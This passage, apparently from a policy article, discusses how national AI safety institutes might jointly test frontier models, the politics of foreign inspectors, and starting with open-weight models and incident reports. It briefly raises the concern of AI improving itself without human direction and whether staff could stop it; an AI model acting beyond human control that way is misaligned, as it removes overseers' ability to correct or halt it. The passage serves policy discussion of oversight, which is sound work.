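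The foreign institute matters because a government may be tempted to clear its own country's most valuable company. Its involvement is also the hardest part to negotiate. The US asked to test American models before the UK did, even though the UK is a close ally. The US and China seem unlikely to let each other's institutes into their laboratories, but they might accept one from a third country that both trusted. Singapore has led two of the network's exercises, but for this role it would need secure facilities and far more computing power than those exercises required.

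Testing finished models would not be enough to check Burnham's main concern, AI that improves itself without human direction. Inspectors would also need to see how a company uses its computers, how much of its research is done by AI and whether staff can stop the AI. Companies regard much of this information as secret, and the institutes have published no joint exercise on it.

An agreement to test and set limits together could begin with incident reports and open-weight models. Institutes in any country can download those models and repeat each other's tests without asking a developer or a foreign government for access. They could show that a developer had crossed an agreed limit, but often only after the model had been released.
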